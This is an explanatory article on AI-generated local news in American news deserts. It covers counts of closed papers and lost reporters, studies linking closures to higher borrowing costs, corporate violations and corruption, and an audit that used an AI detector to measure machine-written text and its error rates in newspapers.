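# AI-generated local news in places that have lost their reporters

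## What local reporters check, and where few or none are left

AI-generated local news is text about a town or county that a language model has written or rewritten and someone publishes as news. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations. It can rewrite a source faithfully, but it can also invent details. Residents read this news on websites, in phone apps and in email newsletters. Some publishers use language models to help their own reporters, while others have nobody in the places they write about. In the United States, AI-generated local news has spread while local newspapers were closing or laying off staff. How much a town gains or loses from this change depends largely on the parts of a reporter's job that readers don't see.

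### What a newsroom does besides write

A reporter on a small paper spends much of the week at meetings of the county commission, the school board and the planning board, even when they produce little news. Someone who attended the last ten meetings will notice when a contract comes back at a higher price or an item drops off the agenda. Between meetings, the reporter requests records such as inspection reports, police logs and officials' emails. Public records laws in the American states and the Freedom of Information Act in Britain require most public bodies to answer, but they often do so slowly, and somebody has to challenge the refusals. Before a story runs, the reporter calls the people it names, partly out of fairness and partly because they are the most likely to know what is wrong with it. After it runs, somebody has to answer readers' complaints.

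Journalists use the word "verification" for checking a claim against something other than the text that makes it, such as a witness, a record, a phone call or a visit. Suppose that after a night of heavy rain, a sheriff's office posts on Facebook that a man has drowned at a low-water crossing, where a road runs through a creek bed.

When a sheriff's office posts about a flood death, the reporter calls to ask whether deputies saw the body or heard about it from a dispatcher. In a flood, a missing man can be reported dead as the story is retold, or two agencies may each report the same body. If the road is open, the reporter drives to the crossing and finds the neighbour who called for help. The reporter also calls the coroner or medical examiner, who rules on identity and cause of death. The sheriff's post isn't enough to establish whether a death such as a heart attack in an evacuated house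 counts as a flood death.

An editor who hasn't spent the night reporting the story then reads the draft and asks where each line came from. Editors catch misspelt names and unchecked claims such as "the first flood death since 1998". They also decide whether to withhold the man's name until his relatives know.

Meanwhile a television station reports two deaths. Either somebody is wrong or the two newsrooms are counting deaths over different hours, so both have a reason to call the coroner again. This check works only if the station did its own reporting, since a station that copied the paper would repeat its mistakes. Cities have been losing this check too. In *Consolidation City* (2026), an article from the Medill Local News Initiative, a research programme at Northwestern University's journalism school, the former television producer Terry Heifetz recalled that Indianapolis had four viable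 TV newsrooms and two print newsrooms in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Mergers have since reduced that number.

The morning after a story about a death runs, the dead man's sister-in-law calls to say that he was 61, not 16, and lived across the county line. The editor checks what she said, since readers make mistakes too, then changes the text, adds a note of what was wrong and, ideally, warns any outlet that picked the story up. This check depends on local people reading the story, and fewer do. Metzger (2025), in *The State of Local News 2025*, found that monthly page views at 100 of the largest American papers had dropped by more than 40% on average in four years.

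A week later, the reporter may ask why the crossing had no gate and find in the commission's minutes that members voted two years earlier to postpone installing one. Rewriting the sheriff's post would not reveal that vote.

This is good practice, but plenty of papers skipped parts of it or printed press releases nearly whole long before language models existed. A language model given only the sheriff's post can repeat what it says, right or wrong, or add a detail that no source supports, which researchers call a hallucination. A publisher could restore some of the checking by also connecting the software to the coroner's records, but the software still couldn't visit the crossing.

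### Counting the places without an outlet

The Medill Local News Initiative publishes the best-known count of places where nobody does this work. In its *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), Zach Metzger, who directs the count, described news deserts as counties "without any source of professional, locally based news". His team found 238 of them in 2026, 26 more than the year before and the largest one-year rise in at least five years. The number rose even though the researchers had added commercial television newsrooms to their database for the first time, which could only take counties off the list.

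The Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 papers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. Illinois lost 30 papers, including more than a dozen that Paddock Publications closed in June 2026. The year's closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, across five counties, with essentially no local journalism.

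That article likens the year's closures to a "raging river", which the numbers only partly support. The 170 closures fell over fourteen months, or about 146 a year. In the 2025 edition Metzger reported 148 papers lost in a year to closures and mergers together, and more than 130 that had shut down. So the pace has risen modestly, or not at all if the 170 include mergers. The annual increase in news deserts, on the other hand, went from 6 to 26. The likeliest explanation is that more of the papers that closed this time were the last source in their county. There was plenty of room for that: in 2025 another 1,525 counties had a single source, usually a weekly. (The total of about 5,400 papers has also barely moved from the 5,419 of September 2025, presumably because researchers added papers as well as removing them.)

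Medill's researchers count local news outlets mostly by hand, using a method Metzger described in 2025. They start from lists kept by state press associations and industry bodies, then read several editions of a paper where they can, to see whether it covers government meetings such as those of the school board. They exclude advertising sheets, community newsletters and most specialist publications, and among networks of websites they also exclude aggregators, message boards and AI-generated content farms. By design, a county can therefore have several sites publishing about it every day and still be a news desert in Medill's count.

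That exclusion removed most of the sites run by Patch, a national network that had more than 11,000 local sites in 2025. There were too many to read, so the researchers wrote a program that pulled the headline, byline, date and address of the ten latest stories on each. They counted a site as active if at least two of those stories were original reporting from the past month. Only 535 sites made it into the database. Almost all the others belonged to Patch AM, a collection of newsletters that aggregate news briefs.

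Digital outlets that do their own reporting are growing in number, but mostly outside the places that have lost their reporters. *National 'State of Local News' Report Names Volume One* (Scherer, 2026) lists about 1,900 digital-only sites among the roughly 8,400 outlets in the 2026 database. In 2025, more than nine in ten such sites were in counties that the US Department of Agriculture classes as metropolitan, while almost 80% of news deserts were in rural counties.

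### Counting the reporters

A second count, the Local Journalist Index, estimates the number of local reporters. It is produced by Muck Rack, which sells media databases and monitoring to public relations departments, and Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public policies to support local newsrooms. The index uses bylines to estimate full-time local reporting capacity, adjusts for part-time work, and expresses the result in "local journalist equivalents". Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives a national average of 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. For a county of 50,000 people, that is a drop from about 20 reporters to about four.

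The estimate depends on many assumptions, which *Taking a closer look at the numbers behind a major new study* (Kennedy, 2025) went through for the index's first edition. The index counted a freelancer as a tenth of a journalist and left out stories without a byline, print papers without a website, and television reports that the station never put online. The researchers also spread big-city journalists over the surrounding area, assigning 60.16% of them to the central county, 26.44% to its suburbs and the rest across the state, in proportions taken from a study of Denver. Muck Rack's data journalist Matt Albasi told WYSU (2025) that if something big happens in a county near a city, somebody from the city will probably come and cover it. That is a fair assumption for a flood, but a city reporter is much less likely to come for a vote to postpone a crossing gate. In Kennedy's own county, Middlesex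 in Massachusetts, removing the adjustment lowered the figure from 11.9 to 8.7 per 100,000.

The 2002 figure comes from an earlier study with a different method, so the 81% decline is a rough estimate. The figure in the 2025 edition was 8.2 per 100,000, but Rebuild Local News warns against reading much into year-to-year changes because the researchers refined their method between editions.

For the 2026 edition, the researchers also looked at what the remaining journalists write about. From 4.2 million articles published between January and March, they kept the 181,949 that they could tie firmly to a local place and sorted them by topic, with some help from AI. In 77% of counties, they found no education story that mentioned a community by name. The share was 76% for health, 77% for the environment and 82% for transport. These similar figures suggest that many counties contributed hardly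 any articles on any subject, either because nobody wrote them or because the database missed them. It would probably miss a weekly that covers every school board meeting but has no website.

### What the counts miss

A paper with very few reporters still counts as one outlet. Merced, a Californian city of some 90,000 people, is not in a news desert, and its paper, the Merced Sun-Star, prints three times a week. But Poynter (2026) reports that in November 2025 the owner, McClatchy, laid off the whole staff except Aysha Pettigrew, a reporting fellow two months into a first job, whose salary came from a University of California programme. Pettigrew told Poynter of days with five stories worth covering and time for two. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional daily, has three news reporters for an area that the Medill Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly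 Parker, who used to work there, said of the outlying counties that "no one's getting there routinely".

The two measures can even conflict. Modoc County, in north-east California, is among the three counties in the state with the fewest people per news outlet, so it looks better served than Chicago or Queens, as Poynter notes. Yet it scores only 0.8 per 100,000 residents on the journalist index, according to *local news collapse triggers loneliness* (O'Dwyer's, 2026). Neither figure is much use alone for a county with so few people, because gaining or losing one part-time reporter would change how well served it looks.

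County-level data can also hide gaps between towns. Massachusetts has no news deserts on Medill's 2025 map, but What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) points out that 351 cities and towns run local government there, and that a town with a strong outlet may border one with none. Counts of outlets or bylines also don't measure whether anyone is checking anything. Steven Waldman, who runs Rebuild Local News, told Kennedy that the index "can't get at the quality or nature of the coverage" and that its bylines include sports and opinion. There is some reason for caution about the index because his coalition wants more public support for local news and Muck Rack built its database for publicists, but the partners release the full dataset for others to check.

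Researchers in other countries count differently, which makes direct comparison hard. In Britain, the trade magazine Press Gazette recorded a net loss of 271 local print titles between 2005 and 2022, but did not examine what the remaining titles cover. The Local News Research Project at Toronto Metropolitan University, which relies partly on reports from the public, recorded more than 500 closed outlets in over 340 Canadian communities between 2008 and 2024. Brazil's Atlas da Notícia found no local outlet in 2,712 of the country's roughly 5,570 municipalities in 2023. That is nearly half, compared with about 8% of American counties, but some of the gap arises because Brazilian municipalities have, on average, about a third as many people as American counties.

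### What gets published there instead

Several kinds of text now appear in these places, and their accounts of the man who drowned at the crossing would differ. An aggregator is a site or app that collects, summarises or rewrites other people's reporting. It would run three sentences from the television station's story and repeat any mistake the station made about the second death. A content farm publishes large volumes of cheap text to earn advertising money or search ranking. It might put out six near-identical pages on the flood, each with a slightly different headline.

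A pink slime site looks like an independent local outlet, but a central operator produces it, often for an undisclosed political or commercial interest. A report of the drowning might appear there next to an attack on a county commissioner, paid for by a rival's backers. A zombie site uses the name or web address of a real newspaper, but people unconnected with the original have filled it with new text. Readers would find the flood story under their old paper's masthead, perhaps with the byline of a reporter who left years ago.

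Automated summaries of public records are the most promising of these. Software turns an official document, such as a police log, an agenda or a meeting transcript, into a short article, and the sheriff's post becomes a news item within minutes. The categories overlap. An AI publisher such as Prism News, which covers counties in New Mexico and Michigan, may use official documents for one item and another outlet's reporting for the next.

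Judging any of these sites means asking who watches officials, who finds errors, and what residents know, and a site can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An automated summary of the commission meeting where members postponed the gate could tell residents about a vote that no reporter attended, provided they see it, which depends on where people in news deserts get their news. But there would still be no reporter in the room to ask the commissioners why, and the studies that link newspaper closures to higher public borrowing costs are mostly about the loss of that kind of scrutiny. If the software got the vote backwards, the mistake would remain until someone who had been at the meeting read the summary, noticed the error, and found someone to tell.

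## What happened to towns after their newspapers closed

Researchers study what a town loses with its newspaper by looking at recorded outcomes, such as interest rates, fines, criminal charges and election results. They can't close papers at random, so they rely on natural experiments, which compare places before and after an event the researchers did not control. The American closures in the main studies all took place by 2018, and none of the studies measured AI text, but they give some idea of what a replacement for a newspaper would have to do.

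### How the comparison works

US local governments pay for schools, hospitals and water systems largely by selling bonds, and the yield on a new bond is the interest rate they pay. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) compared average yields in counties that lost a daily newspaper with yields on bonds from the same state and year in counties that did not.

| | Before | After | Change |
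|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a paper | 4.047% | 3.556% | −0.491 |
| Matched counties | 4.062% | 3.526% | −0.536 |

"After" starts three years after the closure, because these bonds change hands rarely and their prices adjust slowly.

Interest rates were falling generally, so the drop in yields in the top row doesn't show that closing a newspaper makes borrowing cheaper. Yields fell further in the matched counties. Subtracting one change from the other gives a first estimate that the closure raised yields by 0.045 percentage points, or 4.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Economists call this method difference in differences.

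The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had no paper closed. That may not hold, because newspapers tend to close where shops are failing and people are moving away, and lenders may charge such places more anyway. In this sample, population, employment and wages grew slightly faster in the counties that lost papers, which suggests the problem is less serious here. But those are averages over the whole period, and a county could grow for most of twenty years and still be in trouble when its paper closes. Much of the work in these studies therefore goes into ruling out local decline as the explanation.

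### Borrowing costs

Gao and colleagues tracked 1,596 daily papers between 1996 and 2015 and found 204 counties, each with three dailies at most, that lost one. These losses include papers that still published but less often. Of the 296 papers that dropped out of the data, 152 had cut back to fewer than four days a week, and 68 had closed or merged into another paper. Excluding the cutbacks did not significantly change the results.

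The table above does not account for differences between bonds. After adjusting for each bond's size, maturity, insurance and credit rating, and for the county's population and income, the researchers estimated the effect on new bonds at 5.5 basis points. The effect was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the earnings of a project such as a hospital. For general obligation bonds, which it repays from taxes, the rise was about 2 basis points and could easily have been chance.

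The paper's best-known figure, an extra $650,000 per bond issue, assumes an interest rate ten basis points higher on $65 million for ten years, so it applies specifically to revenue bonds. At 5.5 basis points, the extra cost would be about $360,000.

To check for regional decline, the researchers paired each county that lost a paper with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper. A regional slump should raise yields in both. Yields rose by 6.4 basis points where the paper closed and did not rise significantly in the neighbouring county. Closures also had no significant effect in counties that previously had at least four dailies, where readers still had several left. Neither result rules out trouble in a single county, and counties with four dailies differ from one-paper counties in many other ways, but a general slump would be unlikely to produce both results.

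Another test used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising site that took advertising from newspapers as it expanded from city to city. Its arrival could force a paper to close for reasons that had little to do with the county's finances. In counties within 30 miles of a new Craigslist site, the chance of a closure rose by 9.6 percentage points, and that increase raised yields by 4.2 basis points. Gao and colleagues describe this as consistent with their main estimate.

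However, the 4.2 basis points are the effect of Craigslist arriving, and most arrivals did not close a paper, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the main estimate. Dividing 4.2 by 9.6% gives about 44 basis points for each closure, eight times the main estimate. Perhaps the closures that Craigslist caused did unusual damage. More likely, Craigslist also affected yields in other ways, for instance by shrinking the newsrooms of papers that stayed open. The test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't help much in estimating its size.

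Lenders seem to have worried about being repaid. Newspaper closures had no significant effect on yields on insured bonds before 2008, when an insurer would have paid if the government could not. Once the financial crisis had ruined or weakened most insurers, those yields rose by 6.6 basis points after a closure.

### Violations at local plants

Companies may also behave worse when nobody is writing about them. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, used a database of federal penalties to follow 10,647 plants, shops and other sites of listed companies between 2000 and 2017. More than half of the offences were workplace safety violations, and others included pollution and fraud against the government. They defined closures more strictly than the bond study did, excluding mergers and papers that became weeklies or went online only, which left 33 closures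 affecting 1,357 sites.

In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with sites in the same state where no paper had closed. The researchers estimate about $1.2 million in extra penalties per closure.

The average site had only 0.16 violations a year, so most sites had none in most years, and a percentage change from zero cannot be calculated. Heese and colleagues therefore added one to every figure before taking logarithms. This means the 1.1% is a rise in one plus the number of violations, and violations themselves must have risen by a larger percentage. For penalties, the percentage depends partly on whether they are measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. The researchers also report that their results held under a statistical method that can handle zeros, so the increase seems more certain than its exact size.

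To test whether local decline explained the increase, they compared companies within the same county. Large and small companies there face the same economy, but newspapers write more about the large ones. The increase was concentrated at sites belonging to larger companies and to those that local papers covered most, although these differences were only weakly significant. It was also concentrated in counties with a single newspaper. When they assigned closing dates at random 1,000 times, the average effect was close to zero.

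A database of penalties contains only the violations that somebody caught, so regulators who looked harder after a closure could produce the same pattern. Heese and colleagues checked workplace safety inspections and found no significant change. They also looked at toxic releases, which plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency even if they haven't broken a law. Among the 862 sites with such data, releases rose by about 18% after a closure. This is probably the paper's best evidence that companies changed their conduct and weren't just caught more often.

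### Corruption cases

Matherly and Greenwood (2023), in *No News is Bad News*, studied the closure of 65 major American dailies, chosen because smaller papers rarely have the staff for investigations. They compared federal court districts from 1996 to 2018 and found that after a closure the number of corruption cases per resident rose by 7.3%, charges by 6.8% and defendants by 6.0%. Before the closures, charges had not been rising faster in those districts than elsewhere. Drug prosecutions did not change, which suggests that prosecutors had not simply become busier.

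Some federal court districts cover a whole state, so dozens of other outlets may have kept publishing after the closure. It is a little surprising that the loss of one paper is detectable at that scale. The measure of corruption is also broad, including embezzlement and schemes to defraud, which private citizens commit too. The researchers got consistent results, though, with a definition from earlier work.

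The timing is harder to explain. In about 1,400 cases where the researchers could find the dates, charges came an average of nine years after the crime began. Yet the increase is already significant two years after a closure, so many of the schemes behind it probably began while the paper was still publishing. The increase grows to between 12% and 17% after ten years or more, which fits better with the idea that officials took more risks once the paper had closed.

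Matherly and Greenwood repeated the analysis in Brazil, where 65 daily papers closed between 2011 and 2021. Corruption cases rose by about 13%, but the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

To test whether online outlets had made up for the loss, the researchers also added to their model the arrival of nonprofit investigative newsrooms, well-regarded digital news sites, pink slime sites, Craigslist and Patch. None was significantly related to corruption, and the researchers conclude that new forms of online news have not reduced the problem.

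The test does not support so strong a conclusion. For nonprofit newsrooms, the best estimate was a fall of 4% to 6%, nearly as large as the rise after a newspaper closure, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For pink slime sites, the estimates range from no change to a fall of about 4% and are just as uncertain. The analysis also measured what happened when online outlets opened in any district, but did not test whether they helped more in districts that had just lost a paper.

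### Voters and their representatives

The financial studies built on earlier work about elections. The Cincinnati Post closed in 2007, when its 30-year operating agreement with its rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, ended. The two papers had signed the agreement in 1977, so the timing of the closure had little to do with the local economy in 2007. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2009) found that turnout and campaign spending fell in the areas that had relied most on the Post. According to Gao and colleagues, it also found that incumbents were more likely to keep their seats where newspapers had less competition. The case is well chosen, but it covers only one paper with a circulation of about 25,000, in a city that kept a larger daily.

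Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless (2015) found in *As Local News Goes, So Goes Citizen Engagement* that voters in US House elections knew less and took part less where local coverage was thin. Thin coverage may coincide with other things that put people off politics, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Cincinnati study.

James Snyder and David Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) compares congressional districts by how well their boundaries match the areas where newspapers circulate. It is often cited in arguments about newspaper closures, though it does not study them. A paper whose readers live in five districts has little reason to write much about any one member of Congress. Where the match was poor and coverage thin, members did less for their constituents, and less federal money reached the area. This approach has an advantage over studying closures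 because the match depends largely on where the district boundary lies and much less on whether the town is declining.

More recent work has also focused mostly on finance. Ma and colleagues (2025) found that banks charged companies roughly 30 basis points more after a local paper closed, and Li, Peng and Zhang (2025) linked closures to misconduct by financial advisers. Both appear in a research review by the Rebuild Local News coalition, and every study the review describes found harm. The coalition campaigns for local news and may have left out studies that found no effect. Journals also tend to favour studies that find an effect, so the published estimates may be somewhat too high.

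### The $1.1 billion estimate

The same review, Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, uses the bond study to estimate a national cost. Matthew Baker, the coalition's research director, wrote it with Dermot Murphy, who co-wrote the bond study. In June 2026, Poynter reported the $1.1 billion as something local governments in news deserts "spend", but nobody added up actual interest payments.

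In Colorado, for example, governments issued $13.89 billion in bonds in 2025. The calculation assigns $4.4 billion of that to counties classed as news deserts, because 31.5% of residents live in them. Multiplying by 11, the average life of a bond in years, gives $48.2 billion of outstanding debt. An extra 8.6 basis points of interest on that debt comes to $41.5 million a year.

The 8.6 basis point figure is an average of 11 for revenue bonds and 5 for general obligation bonds. The bond study does not support the 5, since its estimate for general obligation bonds was about 2 and not statistically significant. Using the study's overall estimate of 5.5 basis points instead of 8.6 would lower the national total to about $700 million.

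A bigger problem is where the study applies the figure. It counts about 2,000 counties as news deserts, more than eight times as many as Medill did in 2026, because its data cover only the newspapers in an industry yearbook. But 1,863 counties had no daily paper at any time between 1996 and 2015, and Gao and colleagues left those out of their analysis. Most of the $1.1 billion therefore rests on assuming that a county with no daily in those years pays the same penalty as one that lost its daily. Many of the counties without a daily have a weekly. The study describes the $1.1 billion as a lower bound because it leaves out understaffed papers and other costs, but acknowledges that digital outlets might make it too high. The assumption about counties without dailies could make it too high even if digital outlets have made no difference.

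The coalition, Rebuild Local News, also reports that "estimated" municipal borrowing costs are about 17% above average in states that are short of local journalists, though on its website it says these states "pay" the higher costs. This is a correlation, and states with few journalists differ from the rest in income, debt and much else. If the 17% refers to interest rates, it would also be far larger than anything in the bond study, where 5.5 basis points on a yield of about 4% is a rise of roughly 1.4%. The "estimated" costs may instead come from the $1.1 billion calculation. Some of the correlation would then be built in, because the formula assigns higher costs to states with more people in counties without a paper.

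The coalition also points out that counties in the bottom fifth for journalists score 40 on an index of voting, volunteering and charitable giving, against 58 in the top fifth. This is also a correlation, and causation could run in either direction, since people who vote and volunteer are probably more willing to pay for a newspaper.

### Losing a watcher or losing information

When a paper closes, a town loses reporters who watched its officials and a source of local news for residents. The studies above mostly measure both losses together, but the difference matters for AI-generated news. Rewriting press releases and other outlets' stories doesn't involve a reporter watching officials, so it should not undo harm caused by the loss of that scrutiny. If part of the harm comes from a lack of published information, AI-generated text might help, provided it is accurate and people see it.

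Some evidence from the bond market supports the view that newspapers curb waste by watching local governments. After closures, local governments were more likely to refinance their bonds early, which usually loses money. The chance of this rose by 0.42 percentage points a year, from about 3%. Badly informed lenders might charge a government more, but they would not make it refinance at a loss. Gao and colleagues also found higher taxes and more government employees per resident in counties that had lost papers. Those comparisons are less convincing because they do not adjust for how the counties differed before the closure.

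The evidence on toxic releases is similar, since the plants' actual emissions changed, not only what people knew about them. In another paper, *Green Dies in Darkness?*, Jiang and Kong (2021) found that regulators were less likely to discover polluters after a local newspaper closed.

In the corruption study, however, Matherly and Greenwood looked for signs that newspapers had been auditing officials or keeping dishonest candidates out of office, and neither explained the increase. They suspect instead that officials overestimate newspapers, though they found no strong evidence for this either. Law enforcement uncovers most corruption on its own, but an official who sees the paper close may think the danger has passed. If they are right, a replacement would have to worry officials, whether or not it caught many of them. Rewritten press releases are unlikely to do that, but software that compared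 every contract with the previous year's might, if officials believed that somebody would act on what it found.

Other findings favour lost information as the explanation. In counties that had lost a paper, a bond's price varied about 5% more from trade to trade in the first 90 days after it went on sale, which suggests that buyers were less sure what the bond was worth. Companies also seem to have noticed a gap. According to W. P. Carey Magazine, from Arizona State University's business school, White and Kim found that local firms increased their voluntary disclosures, such as press releases and forecasts, by a quarter after a closure. An AI publisher could easily pass these disclosures on, but residents would be reading the company's own account of itself.

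The most direct evidence concerns public notices, the advertisements in which governments announce hearings and other official business. Nakhmurina, Munevar and Samuels (2026), writing for Yale Insights, report that citizens participated less in government decisions after the notices stopped appearing in newspapers. Public notices require no investigative reporting, so if removing them reduces participation, giving residents plain information has some value of its own, and software can do that cheaply.

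The loss of scrutiny is hard to separate from the loss of information for voters, because scrutiny works partly by informing them. Gao and colleagues borrow a model from Andrea Prat and David Strömberg (2013) in which a politician divides a budget between public services and personal gain. In the model, the more voters know about what the politician is doing, the more money goes to services, whether a person or a machine informed them. But the model assumes that accurate information exists, and reporters are the ones who supply it.

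So far, general internet access has not made up for the loss of local newspapers. Closures raised municipal bond yields by 9.0 basis points in states with low internet use and 6.6 in states with high use, and the difference was not significant. The data end in 2015, and internet use is a crude measure of how many people read local news online. In 42 counties that gained a newspaper, yields fell by only one basis point, which could have been chance. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the new papers being small. The finding casts doubt on Rebuild Local News's argument that paying for 15,000 reporters would cover its own cost through cheaper borrowing, and it gives little reason to expect a larger effect from AI-generated news produced without reporters.

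One case in the coalition's review shows how much automated news depends on public records. In Bell, a small city near Los Angeles whose local paper had shut in the late 1990s, the city manager was earning $787,637 a year by 2010. The council had approved the raises at public meetings. An automated summary of the minutes might have alerted residents years earlier, if the minutes gave the amounts. Instead, the story came out after Los Angeles Times reporters asked for the contracts.

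In Harvey, Illinois, which had gone decades without its own newspaper, officials sold bonds to pay for a hotel and diverted at least $1.7 million to the city's running costs. The comptroller also took about $269,000 in undisclosed payments. The city had stopped carrying out the annual audits that state law requires, and important financial records were missing. A language model's summary of the bond documents would have described the planned hotel but not the diversion of money.

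## How much local news is written by AI

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how much local news comes from language models. The researchers collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers that are still publishing and ran each article through an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The detector labelled 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated.

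### How the audit worked

The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the roughly one quarter that they could reach and that had a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week between June 15 and September 15, 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site. They included wire stories, and the Associated Press alone supplied about 4,000 of the articles that appeared in more than one place. The 9.1% is therefore a share of everything these papers put online, and much of that isn't local news.

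The detector, a commercial product called Pangram, splits a text into segments, scores each one and labels the whole. Russell and colleagues reduced its labels to three, and classified 5.2% of articles as "AI-generated", 3.9% as "mixed" and the rest as "human-written". "Mixed" is meant for articles in which some segments look human-written and others don't. But the researchers also included articles that Pangram had labeled "possibly AI" or "likely AI", so some of that 3.9% reflects uncertainty about whether AI wrote the text.

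A mixed label doesn't show how much of the article a model wrote. An article may get this label whether the reporter used ChatGPT for only the last two paragraphs or for all but two.

The labels also don't show who used the model. In a Calexico Chronicle story that Pangram classed as human-written, the researchers found what looked like an AI-written quotation about planting shade trees at schools, and they think the source probably supplied it that way. If a sheriff's office writes a press release with a language model and the local paper prints it in full, Pangram could flag the article even though nobody at the paper used AI.

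### Which papers and which stories

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. The gap shrinks when each paper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it publishes. The average share flagged was then 8.5% at 750 smaller papers and 5.0% at 24 larger ones, and the medians were 2.9% and 1.8%. A statistical test that gives little weight to extreme cases found no significant difference between the two groups. Many small papers had no flagged articles, while at least one had all of its articles flagged.

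So a minority of small papers use AI heavily, and they raise the average. The audit is less informative about the smallest places, because it groups together all papers with a circulation below 100,000, from a weekly that sells 2,000 copies to a big-city daily that sells 90,000. Only about half the newspapers had circulation figures, and most of those figures dated from 2019.

Ownership seems to matter a lot. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two chains of mostly small papers, had rates above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, were under 1%. Chains also use AI for different things. Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories at Advance Publications, which tells readers that it automates them. It flagged about two-thirds of science and technology stories and more than half of lifestyle stories at Boone, and 38% of sports stories at CherryRoad.

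Across all the papers, weather stories had the highest rate of AI use, at 27.7%, but they made up less than 1% of the sample and hardly affect the total. The rate was 11.7% for health and 5.2% for crime and the courts, where a mistake can seriously harm a named person.

The rate was also much higher for articles in other languages, at 31.0% against 8.0% for English, and most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish. Russell and colleagues suggest that bilingual outlets rely more on translation software and other automation, but their own test makes translation an unlikely explanation. When they had a language model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages, Pangram generally gave the translations lower AI scores than the originals. In Spanish, 32 articles changed from an AI label to a human one, and four changed the other way. Other translation software might produce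 different results, but a model probably did more than translate in many of the flagged Spanish articles.

### How often the detector is wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a rate of 0.08% for Pangram on news. If people had written all 186,507 articles, Pangram would wrongly flag about 150 of them at that rate. It flagged 17,059, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be wrong.

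But the 0.08% error rate comes from only 300 human news articles. Jabarian and Imas compared them with imitations by four language models, so the rate amounts to about one error in 1,200 comparisons. They also chose the cut-off score that worked best on those same texts, which makes any detector look more accurate than it is. Even a detector that made no errors on 300 articles could have a true error rate of about 1%. At that rate, about 1,900 articles would have been wrongly flagged, or about a ninth of all those flagged.

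In a larger check in the audit, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles (0.1%, counting mixed labels) that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when hardly anyone was using ChatGPT. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, 50 of them news articles.

Mixed labels may be less reliable than these results suggest. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested a later version of Pangram on essays submitted to a public policy school before ChatGPT was in general use. Pangram wrongly labeled at most 0.1% of them AI-written, but counting mixed labels as well raised the error rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%, depending on the year. Similar rates in the newspaper audit would mean 2,600 to 5,200 wrong flags, and Pangram gave only about 7,300 articles a mixed label. The opinion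 articles are probably the better guide, because admissions essays aren't news and the researchers had first used a language model to strip out formatting. Still, the 5.2% figure is more reliable than the 9.1% figure.

Pangram also mistakes AI-written text for human writing, probably more often than it does the reverse. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers. But when language models had rewritten human abstracts, Pangram called between 26.5% and 45.2% of the results fully human, depending on the field. A short-staffed newspaper might use AI to rewrite press releases in the same way, and an aggregator might do so with other outlets' stories. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) points out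 that Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold, so it may miss light editing altogether. The share of newspaper articles on which AI was used in any way is therefore more likely to be above 9.1% than below it.

Russell and colleagues also ran another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram had labelled human, but on only 78% of those Pangram had labelled AI-generated, classing 108 of those 500 as human. The researchers attribute the gap to how the two products treat mixed text. That can't explain much of it, because Pangram had labelled all 500 fully AI-generated and the researchers counted a "mixed" result from GPTZero as agreement.

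Pangram didn't necessarily exaggerate the total, because GPTZero also flagged 2% of the articles that Pangram had called human. Across the whole sample, GPTZero would remove about 2,100 flags from the AI-generated group and add about 3,400 among the other articles. The detectors would give fairly similar national figures but disagree about thousands of individual articles, which is a good reason not to accuse a particular reporter based on one label.

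Independent tests of Pangram's detector matter because two of the audit's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the detector's technical report, and Spero is Pangram's chief executive. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial interest.

### Errors in the flagged articles

To compare accuracy, Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucination in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones, which gives the paper's figure of 8.2 times. They define a hallucination as fluent text that is factually wrong or unfaithful to its source, but in practice they counted factual errors of any kind, including ordinary mistakes in the human articles.

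Their examples show that they judged a claim by looking for a source outside the article. They compared a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting with the transcript and could not find most of its quotations. Many resembled things people had said, but in different words. The Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the expiry date of a programme that ends in 2027. An Advocate-Messenger article about the paper's own history said that it printed five days a week, but it prints only two.

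Another example is harder to blame on a language model. The LA Sentinel printed a claim that 52% of adult women in the US are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", so it could be a speaker's claim that nobody checked.

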